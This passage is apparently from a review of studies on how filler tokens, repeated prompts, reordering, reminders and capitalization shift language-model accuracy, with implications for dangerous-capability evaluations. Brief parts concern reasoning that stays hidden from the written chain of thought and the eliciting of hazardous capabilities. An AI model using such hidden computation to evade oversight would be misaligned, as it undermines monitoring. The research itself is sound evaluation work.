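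These gains are small compared with those from written reasoning. When Opus 4.5 could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, it solved 90.6% of the competition problems. Giving it five copies of the problem instead closed only about an eighth of the gap between its baseline score and 90.6%.

Greenblatt cautions that both sets of problems involve a lot of arithmetic, so he can't tell from his data whether extra tokens help with anything else. They did help on word problems where arithmetic isn't the hard part for a person, but arithmetic may still be what limits a model that can't write out its steps.

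The competition problems may also have appeared in the models' training data. Greenblatt rejected several better-known sets because Opus 4.5 solved 80% to 90% of their problems without reasoning, regardless of difficulty, which suggests memorization. On the problems he kept, accuracy fell steadily as difficulty rose. He thinks most of these problems were probably in the training data, but usually without the answer next to the question. Memorization is much less of a concern for the random arithmetic expressions, on which the gains were larger.

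### Differences between models

Greenblatt ran a shorter comparison on more models. The figures show the percentage of arithmetic problems answered correctly. The baseline for Opus 4.5 differs slightly from the one above because he used only 600 of the problems in some experiments.

| Model | One copy | Ten copies | Filler to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 68.3 | 31.8 |
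| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 60.3 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7 | 13.5 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.3 | 14.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.2 | 15.5 | 15.0 |

The changes for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B could all be due to chance. Greenblatt thinks models become able to use repeats fairly suddenly once they are capable enough, and that the benefit is then roughly constant. He estimates that repeats let such a model solve competition problems that take a strong student about 1.3 times as long. In his tests, the earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, which is newer than the models in the 2023 experiments. GPT-4's performance did not change significantly.

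Gemini 3 Pro's large drop probably doesn't reflect a loss of ability, since filler raised its score on competition problems from 46.1% to 53.3%. Greenblatt could not turn off this model's reasoning, so he counted any reply that contained reasoning as wrong. In later experiments, Gemini models reasoned much more often under some filler and repeat settings. If that happened here, the model lost points because its replies contained reasoning. Either way, an evaluator who tried only filler would have reached the wrong conclusion.

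For some models, the gains from repeats seem to depend on the content of the second copy. GPT-5.2 gained 8.3 points from repeats but only 1.2 from filler, and Qwen3-235B gained significantly on competition problems only from repeats. Opus 4.5 gained almost as much from counting as from repeats, which suggests that on short mathematics problems it mainly benefits from the extra positions.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on the same type of arithmetic and on multiplying four-digit numbers. With a count to 100 as filler, Opus 4.5's score rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic, very close to Greenblatt's result, and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication and nothing on arithmetic. GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% on arithmetic without filler, though OpenAI's interface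 does not let testers force an immediate answer by writing the start of the reply. For the strongest models, these problems may now be too easy to reveal any effect of filler.

### Computation or expectation

Extra text could also affect the answer by changing what the model takes the situation to be. A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that a model might treat a prompt with extra space as one in which a correct answer is expected. Greenblatt's original prompt did say that the filler was there to give the model "extra space to process the problem", so he tried other versions on Opus 4.5, using the competition problems:

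| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
| Promise of filler, but no filler | 45.8% |
| Filler without an explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler described as extra space | 51.1% |
| Filler described as a distraction | 51.1% |

The promise alone did almost nothing, and the filler worked whatever the prompt called it. Greenblatt added that repeats and several kinds of filler give similar gains, even though they would presumably suggest different things to the model. This is strong evidence that the wording did not cause the gain in Opus 4.5. However, the 300 numbers could still change the model's behavior in some general way unrelated to computation.

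Brauer and colleagues addressed that possibility by examining the internal vectors of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They used the logit lens, which maps a vector from partway through the model to its highest-scoring tokens. On questions like the one about tungsten and carbon, the first number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When a model answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

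They then tested whether the answer depends on what the model stores at the dots. For a question such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", they replaced the model's stored vectors at the dots with those from a question that added 93 to a different fact. With 100 dots, the answer to the other question rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible outputs, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer. A general signal that somebody expects a correct answer would be the same for both questions, so it can't explain this result.

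Even so, the experiment does not prove that all of the improvement comes from extra computation. With filler present, the answer position drew much less on the question, so some of the computation at the dots may replace computation that the model would otherwise do elsewhere.

Baherwani and colleagues found a case that extra computation can't explain. When Qwen3-235B multiplied numbers with no solved examples in the prompt, filler helped even when they blocked the filler tokens from drawing on any earlier text, so those tokens can't have computed anything about the numbers. They suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention or shifted the positions of other tokens. They also found that lists of animals or fruits cut another Qwen model's multiplication score from 90.6% to nearly zero, as the model stopped using the short answer format and wrote at length.

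It is also unclear why parallel computation should help with problems whose steps have to happen in order. A reader on the Redwood Research blog guessed that repeats might make the task more salient, or that the model might make many unreliable attempts in parallel and settle on the most common result. Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 on such a problem, a chain of equations in which each value depends on the one before, and filler raised its accuracy from 31.1% to 61.0%. The intermediate values appeared in the same order across the layers as they did without filler, but at many more positions. That pattern is consistent with many simultaneous attempts, but nobody has shown that the model combines them by anything like a vote.

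Good evidence supports the computation explanation in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on problems with clear intermediate values. For Opus 4.5, whose internal vectors are not public, the evidence comes only from its answers.

### Why periods did nothing in one test

Leviathan and colleagues padded their prompts with periods and saw no improvement. Their choice of filler probably doesn't explain this result. In Greenblatt's test, a repeated ellipsis raised Opus 4.5's score on competition problems from 45% to 50%, and counting and placeholder Latin text each raised it to 51%. Brauer and colleagues also found that dots worked about as well as counting or the alphabet, although scrambled sequences did worse.

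The choice of models explains more. Greenblatt tested filler on three of the seven models that Leviathan and colleagues used: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. None gained significantly on arithmetic, and only DeepSeek-V3 gained slightly on competition problems, from 28.2% to 30.4%. Most of the other four were smaller models of about the same age. Claude 3.7 Sonnet might have been an exception, since it gained four points from repeats, but Greenblatt had no filler results for it.

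The task matters as well. With 100 or more filler items, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on Brauer and colleagues' questions like the one about Mozart's age rose from 54% to about 72%. These questions require the model to find a value and then use it in a further step. Many of the benchmark questions in the periods test are multiple-choice science questions, where a model often has to recognize a fact and has little to calculate.

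The prompts differed in other ways too. Brauer and colleagues included five solved examples with filler, which showed that an answer follows the dots, whereas Leviathan and colleagues told the model to ignore the periods. Solved examples can reverse the effect of filler. In Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, random numbers and the digits of pi lowered Qwen3-235B's multiplication score with no examples in the prompt and raised it with ten. Greenblatt also believes that Leviathan and colleagues did not force immediate answers. A model that can write a few words first already has some extra positions, so periods would add less.

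An evaluator who tries one kind of filler on one model and sees no change therefore learns little about other models or questions.

### Questions with two and three steps

Greenblatt extended this work to questions that combine facts instead of numbers. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), he asked questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to recall one fact and use it to find another, without writing out any steps before it answers.

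Earlier results on such questions were hard to interpret, because a model may have seen the two facts together or may guess a common answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this by training models on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one of the two was real. Greenblatt used only real facts and tried to limit shortcuts by choosing unrelated ones. The questions also had enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time.

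| Model and question | No filler | Filler to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, two steps | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, three steps | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4, two steps | 17% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4, three steps | 5% | 7% |

Repeating the question worked about as well. On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance, as one would expect if filler adds positions but no layers. Lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle, at least for Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of the individual steps correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

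The effect of filler can be large. On one question, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 20% without filler to 80% with it. Greenblatt asked for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Euler died at 76 and a cube has six faces, so the answer is lead, number 82.

The Gemini results depend on the model not doing any hidden reasoning. Greenblatt estimates a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated them. He limited replies to 20 tokens and found that a much higher limit made little difference.

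In a related test, the model had to add two facts together, and computation may not fully explain why repeats helped. With no solved examples, five copies of the question raised Opus 4.5's score from 64.7% to 84.7%, almost the same as the 85.7% it reached with five copies and ten examples. The repeats seem to have served the same purpose as the examples. Greenblatt does not know why, but both may clarify what kind of answer to give.

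These questions resemble a dangerous-capability evaluation more than nested arithmetic does, since a test of weapons knowledge may require a model to combine facts it knows separately. Extra tokens could raise the score on such a test if the model must answer immediately. However, Greenblatt chose unrelated facts. The facts in a real scientific problem tend to appear together in training text, so a model may need less help to connect them.

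### Models that restate the prompt themselves

A model can give itself more room for computation by writing filler text before it answers. Brauer and colleagues told Kimi K2.5 not to reason in words and gave it examples with filler, and it produced the filler in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots, and to 45.8% when it counted to 25.

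Models that reason in writing often write out the question again. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes as Anchors*, found that three open reasoning models began by restating the problem in 71% to 86% of their solutions to GSM8K problems. A typical solution opens with "Okay, let me see" and then restates the question and the quantities given. This restatement serves as a second copy of the prompt and adds many extra positions for computation. Both effects may help explain why repeating the prompt did so little for models that reasoned step by step.

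To test whether the restatement matters, Hao and colleagues took solutions that had ended in a wrong answer and cut them off halfway. They let the model continue either directly or after the words "now I need to look back at the question again:". These are the shares of problems that the models then got right:

| Model | Continued directly | After the added phrase |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15.9% | 26.2% |
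| Qwen3-8B | 21.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 10.6% | 10.6% |

Only the first two models had training in written reasoning, so the ability to use such a reminder may come from that training. But the phrase does not itself repeat the question. It could have helped by prompting the model to doubt its earlier work, and the experiment had no neutral phrase for comparison.

Hao and colleagues also trained models on two versions of the same solutions, one that opened by restating the problem and one that did not. Qwen3-8B-Base reached 94.2% on GSM8K when trained with the restatements and 90.8% without them. The solutions with restatements were longer, averaging 175 tokens against 136, so some of the difference may come from the extra tokens. The DeepSeek model did slightly worse with the restatements under strict scoring, at 78.2% against 80.5%.

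## Order, position and reminders in long inputs

Repeating a prompt lets a model process the early parts again with the later parts available. Reordering changes which parts come early, without adding any text. The effect depends on what is moved, such as the premises of an argument, worked examples, answer options or instructions. In a long task, distance matters too, because an instruction given at the start may be tens of thousands of tokens back by the time the model has to act on it.

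### Premises in a reasoning problem

A person can conclude C from "if A then B", "if B then C" and "A is true", whatever order the statements come in. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can do the same in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They generated logic problems with rules made from invented words, such as "If fum, then wozz", and asked for a proof in written steps. They counted a proof as correct only if every step was valid. They listed the rules either in the order the proof uses them (forward) or in reverse (backward).

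These are the percentages of correct proofs when the problem had 12 rules and the proof needed all of them:

| Model | Forward | Shuffled | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 65.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The models tended to use the rules in the order listed. When the next rule did not yet apply, they often made up a fact that would let them use it. Adding irrelevant rules widened the gap between orders. The models wrote out their reasoning, but this was evidently not enough to remove the effect of order.

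Chen and colleagues also rewrote 220 school mathematics problems with the sentences in a different order. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. These drops probably overstate the effect of a typical reordering, because the researchers found candidates by trying different orders until a model failed. Some of the rewritten problems are also harder for people. In one, a man withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, spends half of the remaining bills after getting home, triples his money and changes it into $5 bills. Only the sentence just before the final question mentions that he lost 10 bills on the way home. Readers usually expect a story to follow the order of events, and the incorrect solution printed in the paper subtracts the lost bills at the end.

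Later studies found that the best order varies between models. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) examined inferences from generalizations that allow exceptions. On one type of inference, putting the specific premise before the general one raised Code Llama 13B's accuracy from 0% to about 80%, but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reversing the premises significantly reduced human-like fallacies in more than half of the models it tested.

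More recently, *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Tao, 2026) tested 16 small models on chains of rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, mixed with irrelevant rules and presented in 50 different orders. The more accurate models' internal vectors distinguished the orders more clearly, with rank correlations between 0.62 and 0.86. A model can therefore represent the order of the premises and still answer correctly. Tao averaged accuracy over the orders, so these results don't show how much a bad order lowers accuracy.

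### Orders that give away part of the solution

GPT-4-turbo scored 82.0% with shuffled rules and 96.5% with the rules in forward order, where the next rule that the proof needs is always the next one on the list. With shuffled rules, the model has to search for that rule at every step. The forward order makes the task easier, so the higher score is not a better measure of the ability that the shuffled version tests. Only someone who already has the proof can put the rules in forward order. This order therefore adds information about the answer, much as capitalizing the correct option would, and does not count as a salience manipulation.

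Evaluators can check a reordering by asking whether someone who didn't know the solution could make the same change to every question. Moving the question above the answer options passes this check. But if a model has to plan a laboratory procedure, listing the materials in the order they are used would do part of the planning for it, and a higher score would partly reflect the evaluator's knowledge.

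The model can also do the reordering itself, in which case any gain reflects its own ability. *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models*, an honors thesis (Reicin, 2026), offers some evidence for this. Reicin put many rephrased questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* into one prompt. The model had to answer them in sequence in the linear version and out of sequence in the jumping version. Across 10,000 evaluations of six open models, accuracy fell by up to 72% in the jumping version. Roughly 33% to 60% of the failures came from breaking the required order rather than from a lack of knowledge.

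The jumping version is a different task, since the model also has to keep track of where to go next. But both versions need the same facts, so the jumping version would still mislead an evaluator who wanted to measure knowledge. Reicin then tried prompts that asked for more structure, with up to 300 questions at a time. These prompts raised the share of steps that models attempted from about 21% to 90%, but raised accuracy only from about 2% to 22%. Models did about 17% better when they wrote out their own path through the questions than when the prompt supplied a path in the same format, so the advantage can't have come from the experimenter giving away the path.

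### Worked examples

Many evaluators put a few solved questions before the one they want answered, as Greenblatt did in his filler experiments. The order of these examples could affect the answer, because under causal attention the model processes each example using only the ones before it, and the last example is closest to the question. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review, lists example order among the trivial changes that can move accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. However, *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) attributes the 76-point figure to changes in formatting, such as spacing and separators, so it is not an estimate of the effect of example order alone.

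The examples can also bias a model toward certain answer letters. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved the correct answer to the same letter in every MMLU question, then repeated the test for each of the four letters. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the accuracy gap between the best and worst letters grew from 15.3 points without examples to 56.9 points with five. The gap grew from 1.6 to 10.1 points for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, but shrank from 3.6 to 2.2 points for GPT-5.2.

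Li and colleagues suggest that the letters of the correct answers in the examples may have been unevenly distributed. Their experiment compares having examples with having none, so it does not isolate the effect of order either. But it gives evaluators a reason to vary the examples, since using the same five for a whole test may bias every answer in the same way.

### Answer options

*Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an early study by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka that found accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% across benchmarks when the answer options were reordered. They conjectured that the gaps arise when a model is unsure between its top two or three choices.

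A model may change its answer when the options move, and it may also favor certain letters. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, worked out how these behaviors are related. They rotated the options of each question so that every option appeared once at every letter. If the model always chooses the same option, its answers fall once on each letter, so only questions with changing answers can make the totals uneven. This gives an exact formula:

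std(f) = FL × std(g)

Here FL is the *flip rate*, the share of questions on which the model's choice changes. The symbol f stands for the shares of all answers that fall on each letter, and g stands for the same shares among only the questions where the choice changes. The standard deviation, std, measures how uneven the shares are.

For example, suppose a model changes its answer on 20% of four-option questions when the options are reordered, and half of its answers to those questions are A. Then 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% = 30% of all its answers are A, instead of 25%. A model that changes its answer on 40% of questions, but chooses A for only 37.5% of those answers, reaches the same 30%. Counting letters is therefore a poor way to measure how many answers depend on the order.

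Across 41 versions of open models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy. Flips were concentrated on questions whose two leading options had similar probabilities, which supports Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture.

A preference for certain letters does not fully explain the effect of option order. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports an experiment with 20 options per question that reordered only the options the model had practically ruled out. The plausible ones kept their positions and letters. This still changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers, while reordering all the options changed 17.8%.

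Larger models and written reasoning reduce the problem. These are the gaps that Li and colleagues found between the best and worst letters on MMLU, in percentage points and without worked examples:

| Model | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The improvement varies by language. On Chinese versions of the questions, GPT-5.2 had a 20.8-point gap even with step-by-step reasoning.

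Ordinary tests don't put every correct answer at the same letter, so these gaps are larger than an evaluator would normally see. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used more typical orders in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*. They gave six recent language models 1,700 difficult questions in eight different orders, with little or no reasoning before the answer. Each model's accuracy varied by at most 2.59 points across the orders.

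Individual answers changed much more than the totals. When the options appeared in reverse, GPT-6.1-sol lost 56 correct answers, gained 62 and replaced one wrong answer with another on 52 questions. But its answers also varied on 18% of questions when the researchers sent each question eight times with the options in the same order. Across the six models, changing the order raised the share of questions with a changed answer by only 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points over repeating the question unchanged. Most of the changes would have occurred without reordering, because these models generate text partly at random.

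*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that shuffling the options on a law school admission test changed 0.5% to 6.2% of leading models' results and 25% to 30% of small models' results. Gains and losses were about equal in the small models, which the paper interprets as a sign of random variation. But the same balance could also arise if a new order helped on some questions and hurt on as many others. Distinguishing these explanations requires repeated runs in one order.

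*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also found a small position effect in a dangerous domain. In its escalation scenarios, Claude chose the first of five positions 22.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if choices were spread evenly. With 29,580 answers, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The benchmark measures which actions a model favors, not what it can do, so it is only indirect evidence about capability tests.

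The order of the options is thus unlikely to change a leading model's total score much on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, at least in English. It could matter more for a small model or one that must answer immediately. Leviathan and colleagues' results suggest that putting the options before the question matters more than how the options are ordered. *Bits or permutations?* also cites work by Tamba, who could detect position bias only when base accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. When a model gets nearly everything right, there is little room for the order to make a difference.

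### Instructions and the material they govern

An instruction such as "list every safety violation" can come before a report, where the model can use it while processing the report, or after the report, where it is close to the answer. Putting it in both places gives both advantages, though Shaier and colleagues found that this barely helped with simple questions about a passage.

Eliav studied a different kind of placement. He asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules, such as a word limit, forbidden words and an exact closing sentence. The rules appeared either in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, or in the user's message. He also wrote them in four formats: plain text, prose, a table and markdown, which marks headings and lists with symbols. A program checked every rule. These are the percentages of essays that followed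 all of them:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

Small error rates can produce the fall to zero without a sudden breakdown. A model with a 95% chance of following each rule would follow all 10 rules in a list about 60% of the time, all 40 about 13% of the time, and all 80 less than 2% of the time. An evaluator who requires perfect compliance with a long list may therefore record a complete failure by a model that follows nearly every rule.

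Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share that Claude Haiku followed by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini Flash's share by 8.7. Qwen 35B's share rose by 5.1 points, Qwen 27B's fell by 1.8, and Claude Sonnet 5's did not clearly change. The rules came before the request for an essay in both placements, so causal attention does not obviously explain these differences. The models may have learned in training to treat the two kinds of message differently.

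No format was reliably best, but Gemini Flash did much worse with some. With 80 rules, the share it followed was 10.7 points lower when the rules were in prose than in plain text, and 15.0 points lower when they were in a table. Many of the affected replies contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's internal checking of the rules. A score of zero for such a reply is weak evidence about whether the model can write the essay.

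### The middle of a long input

Around 2023, researchers found that models often overlook information in the middle of a long input. Li and colleagues recall that GPT-3.5 lost more than 20 points when the document with the answer was in the middle instead of at the beginning or end.

A similar test on newer models used 20 documents per question and placed the relevant one in each of five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Most models still did best when the relevant document was at the start or end. The DeepSeek models' scores varied less by position when they reasoned before answering.

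Much longer inputs remain difficult. In a second experiment, Eliav gave models an invented encyclopedia of up to 512,000 tokens and asked for facts from it. Up to about 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of the questions correctly. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 answered between 66.7% and 86.7% correctly, depending on the format of the text. The gap between formats was largest at 128,000 tokens, where Claude Haiku scored 38.3% with plain text and at least 81.7% with each of the other three formats, although all four contained the same facts.

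In three-quarters of its wrong answers with 512,000 tokens of markdown, Claude Sonnet 5 replied that it had insufficient information, so not all of these errors were failures to find the fact. Evaluators of long tasks should therefore count such replies separately from incorrect answers, and try another format before concluding that a model lacks the ability. They can't know in advance which format will work best, because plain text was the worst for Claude Haiku and the best for Sonnet 5 at its longest input.

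### Tasks that arrive over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model receives a task piece by piece. In one problem, the model must work out how long it will take Jay to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the divided version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give the rate at which he makes snowballs, the number he needs and the rate at which they melt, and the model replies after each message.

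"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" reports more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, based on 600 instructions from six tasks, including programming, database queries and school mathematics. Splitting each instruction across several turns lowered performance by an average of 39%. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others.

Laban and colleagues then tested two forms of repetition with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on four of the tasks. These are the average scores, out of 100:

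| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all the pieces in a final message | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Listing the pieces in one message worked almost as well as the original instruction, so the rewording did little harm. The loss came from spreading the pieces over a conversation. Repeating the earlier pieces at every turn recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. Restating everything at the end recovered about half, but in real use the software can't identify the last turn in advance.

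Even with the full task restated at the end, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than when it was given the same list in a fresh prompt. The remaining difference must come from the earlier conversation. Laban and colleagues found that models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early and kept relying on it after new information had made it wrong. A reminder makes the instructions more prominent but leaves those earlier attempts in the prompt.

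The models kept most of their ability. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times and compared the best and worst outcomes. Dividing the task lowered the score in the best runs by only 16%, but more than doubled the gap between the best and worst runs. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the best runs may matter most, since a malicious user can start again. An average over such conversations, or a single attempt, could make the model look considerably less capable than it is.

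### Reminders in agent tasks

Many dangerous-capability tests are agent tasks, such as breaking into a computer network. A program called a scaffold gives the model a goal, runs the command the model writes, adds the output to the prompt and has the model write the next command. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, then after 50 steps the goal is about 100,000 tokens from the end of the input. The model can still use the goal, but its attention is divided between the goal and all the text added since.

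The scaffold can restate the goal and the rules at the end of the prompt before each new step, deleting the previous reminder to save space. Google Cloud's *prompt design strategies* suggests something similar for ordinary prompts. Its sample template ends with an optional recap of the key points, especially constraints and the output format, but includes no measurement of how much the recap helps.

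Another option is to start a new prompt that contains the goal and a summary of progress. Laban and colleagues' results suggest that this could work better than a reminder, because it removes failed attempts as well as moving the goal nearer the end of the input. However, the summary could leave out a discovery that the agent needs later.

In either case, the added text should contain only what the model was told at the start or found out for itself. "Your goal is to read the protected file" is a reminder, but "you have not yet checked the backup folder" is a hint if the evaluator knows that the password is there. Having the model write its own summary avoids this problem.

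Those experiments are only a partial guide to agent tasks. An agent usually has its complete goal from the beginning, so it needs to guess less about what the user wants. When Laban and colleagues divided a translation task, which a model can complete a few sentences at a time, the two models they tested did not get worse. But an agent's record can grow far longer than these conversations, and an early mistake can affect every later step.

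Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, measured how errors caused by the order of options build up over several steps. They tested ten decision models, which choose from a list of options without writing any text. Some systems use such models to pick an agent's next tool. On web tasks, when a model had to be right under every tested order of the options, the most robust of the ten kept 88.8% of its average success at the first step and 53.8% by the fifth. This is a strict standard, since one bad order at any step counts as a failure. But it shows how a weakness that lowers a model's score by a few points on a single question can decide the outcome of a long task, so agent tests are a natural place to compare runs with and without reminders.

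## Capital letters and words of emphasis

Capital letters change only how words look, unlike reordering and reminders, which change where something appears in the prompt. Words of emphasis add a remark such as "This is very important to my career." The evidence that either technique raises scores is much weaker than the evidence for repetition.

### What capitals change

Capitalizing text changes the tokens a model receives, and often how many there are. Llama 3, for example, represents "running" as one token but "RUNNING" as two, "RUN" and "NING". Dillitzer and colleagues found that, for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, capitalizing a whole prompt increased its token count by 7.74%, while capitalizing only a short phrase increased it by about 1%.

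A model can also learn associations with capital letters from its training text. Warnings, headings and contracts often capitalize important words, but acronyms, advertisements and angry comments use capitals too. A model could therefore learn to give capitalized words more weight without learning that they indicate the right answer.

### The letter-case study

Dillitzer and colleagues tested 13 models. Nine process only text, and two of those reason in writing before they answer. The other four also process images. The main benchmarks for the text models were MMLU-Pro, ARC Challenge and SQuAD.

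In each prompt, the researchers picked a *target span*, meaning the words to emphasize, and applied 15 case patterns from five families. These are examples from each family, with "air" as the target:

| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Same case throughout | A. SALT B. AIR C. WATER |
| Target in capitals | A. salt B. AIR C. water |
| Target in title case | A. salt B. Air C. water |
| Target in alternating case | A. salt B. aIr C. water |
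| Target in lowercase, often with the rest in capitals | A. SALT B. air C. WATER |

To measure attention, they recorded the weights in the model's last layer just before it produced its first token. They left out the system prompt and special tokens, then rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 100%. The result is the share of attention that goes to the target.

On Qwen2.5-7B, capitalizing the target raised this share from roughly 4% to 6%. Average accuracy across the three benchmarks rose by up to 1.85 points. For one of these benchmarks, ARC, the percentages match a sample of only 117 questions, and the gain was a single question.

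Alternating case drew even more attention, raising it by up to 2.77 points, but lowered accuracy by up to 2.88 points. More attention to the right words is therefore not enough to improve an answer. The model may give a word like "cOrReCt" a lot of weight and still have trouble reading it, since alternating case moved the model's internal vectors further from those of the ordinary text than capitals did. The average similarity was 0.34 for alternating case and 0.50 for capitals, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Capitals probably do not draw attention only because models associate them with importance, since alternating case drew more attention and does not signal importance in ordinary writing.

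Llama-3.1-8B had both the largest gain and the largest loss. Its average accuracy rose by 8.95 points with the target in capitals and fell by 13.96 points with the target in alternating case. On ARC, alternating case cut its accuracy from 72.65% to 41.88%.

Dillitzer and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B which single word had received its primary focus in each of 500 sentences. The model named the target word 12.6% of the time when that word was in ordinary case and 93.0% when it was in capitals. This shows that the model can detect and report capitals, but it is weaker evidence that the model can observe its own attention, because picking the most unusual-looking word would give the same result.

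Capitals had almost no effect on the two text-only reasoning models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and gpt-oss-20B, usually changing their accuracy by less than half a point. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that written reasoning filters out the influence of letter case, as it weakens some other prompt effects. But with ordinary case these models scored only 3.74% and 0.33% on MMLU-Pro, far below what guessing would give. Something must have gone wrong with their answers, perhaps a length limit that cut them off. Because the models got almost nothing right under any prompt, we can't tell from their results whether capitals help.

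The attention results don't support the explanation either, because the researchers measured attention before the models had written any reasoning. The increases were small in absolute terms, but so were the starting values. On ARC, capitals raised the target's share of attention from 0.6% to 0.9% in Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 6.1% to 8.2% in Qwen2.5-7B, similar proportional increases.

To test models that process images, the researchers changed the case of an object's name in a text description and left the picture unchanged. Unusual case shifted attention from the picture to the text by a relative average of 12.41%. The largest shift, 43.74%, occurred in a reasoning model, so reasoning did not dampen the effect there.

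### How the capitals could give away the answer

The target spans came from the benchmarks' answer labels, so in a multiple-choice question only the correct option was in capitals. This is an *answer leak*, meaning that the experimenter used the answer key to place the emphasis, which reveals the right answer to the model.

Dillitzer and colleagues chose this design to study how case affects attention without errors from a program that guesses which words matter. They say they are describing a property of models rather than offering a method for raising scores. The design is reasonable for that purpose, but it can't show that capitals uncover a latent capability.

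The study does include one pattern with no leak, in which the whole prompt is in capitals. These are the accuracy figures on MMLU-Pro, in percent, for the seven text models that answer directly:

| Model | Ordinary case | Whole prompt in capitals | Correct answer in capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 14.46 | 13.30 | 16.96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.53 | 21.70 | 29.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.94 | 23.86 | 32.17 |
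| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.59 | 28.10 | 44.39 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.84 | 29.68 | 45.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.07 | 39.57 | 41.65 |
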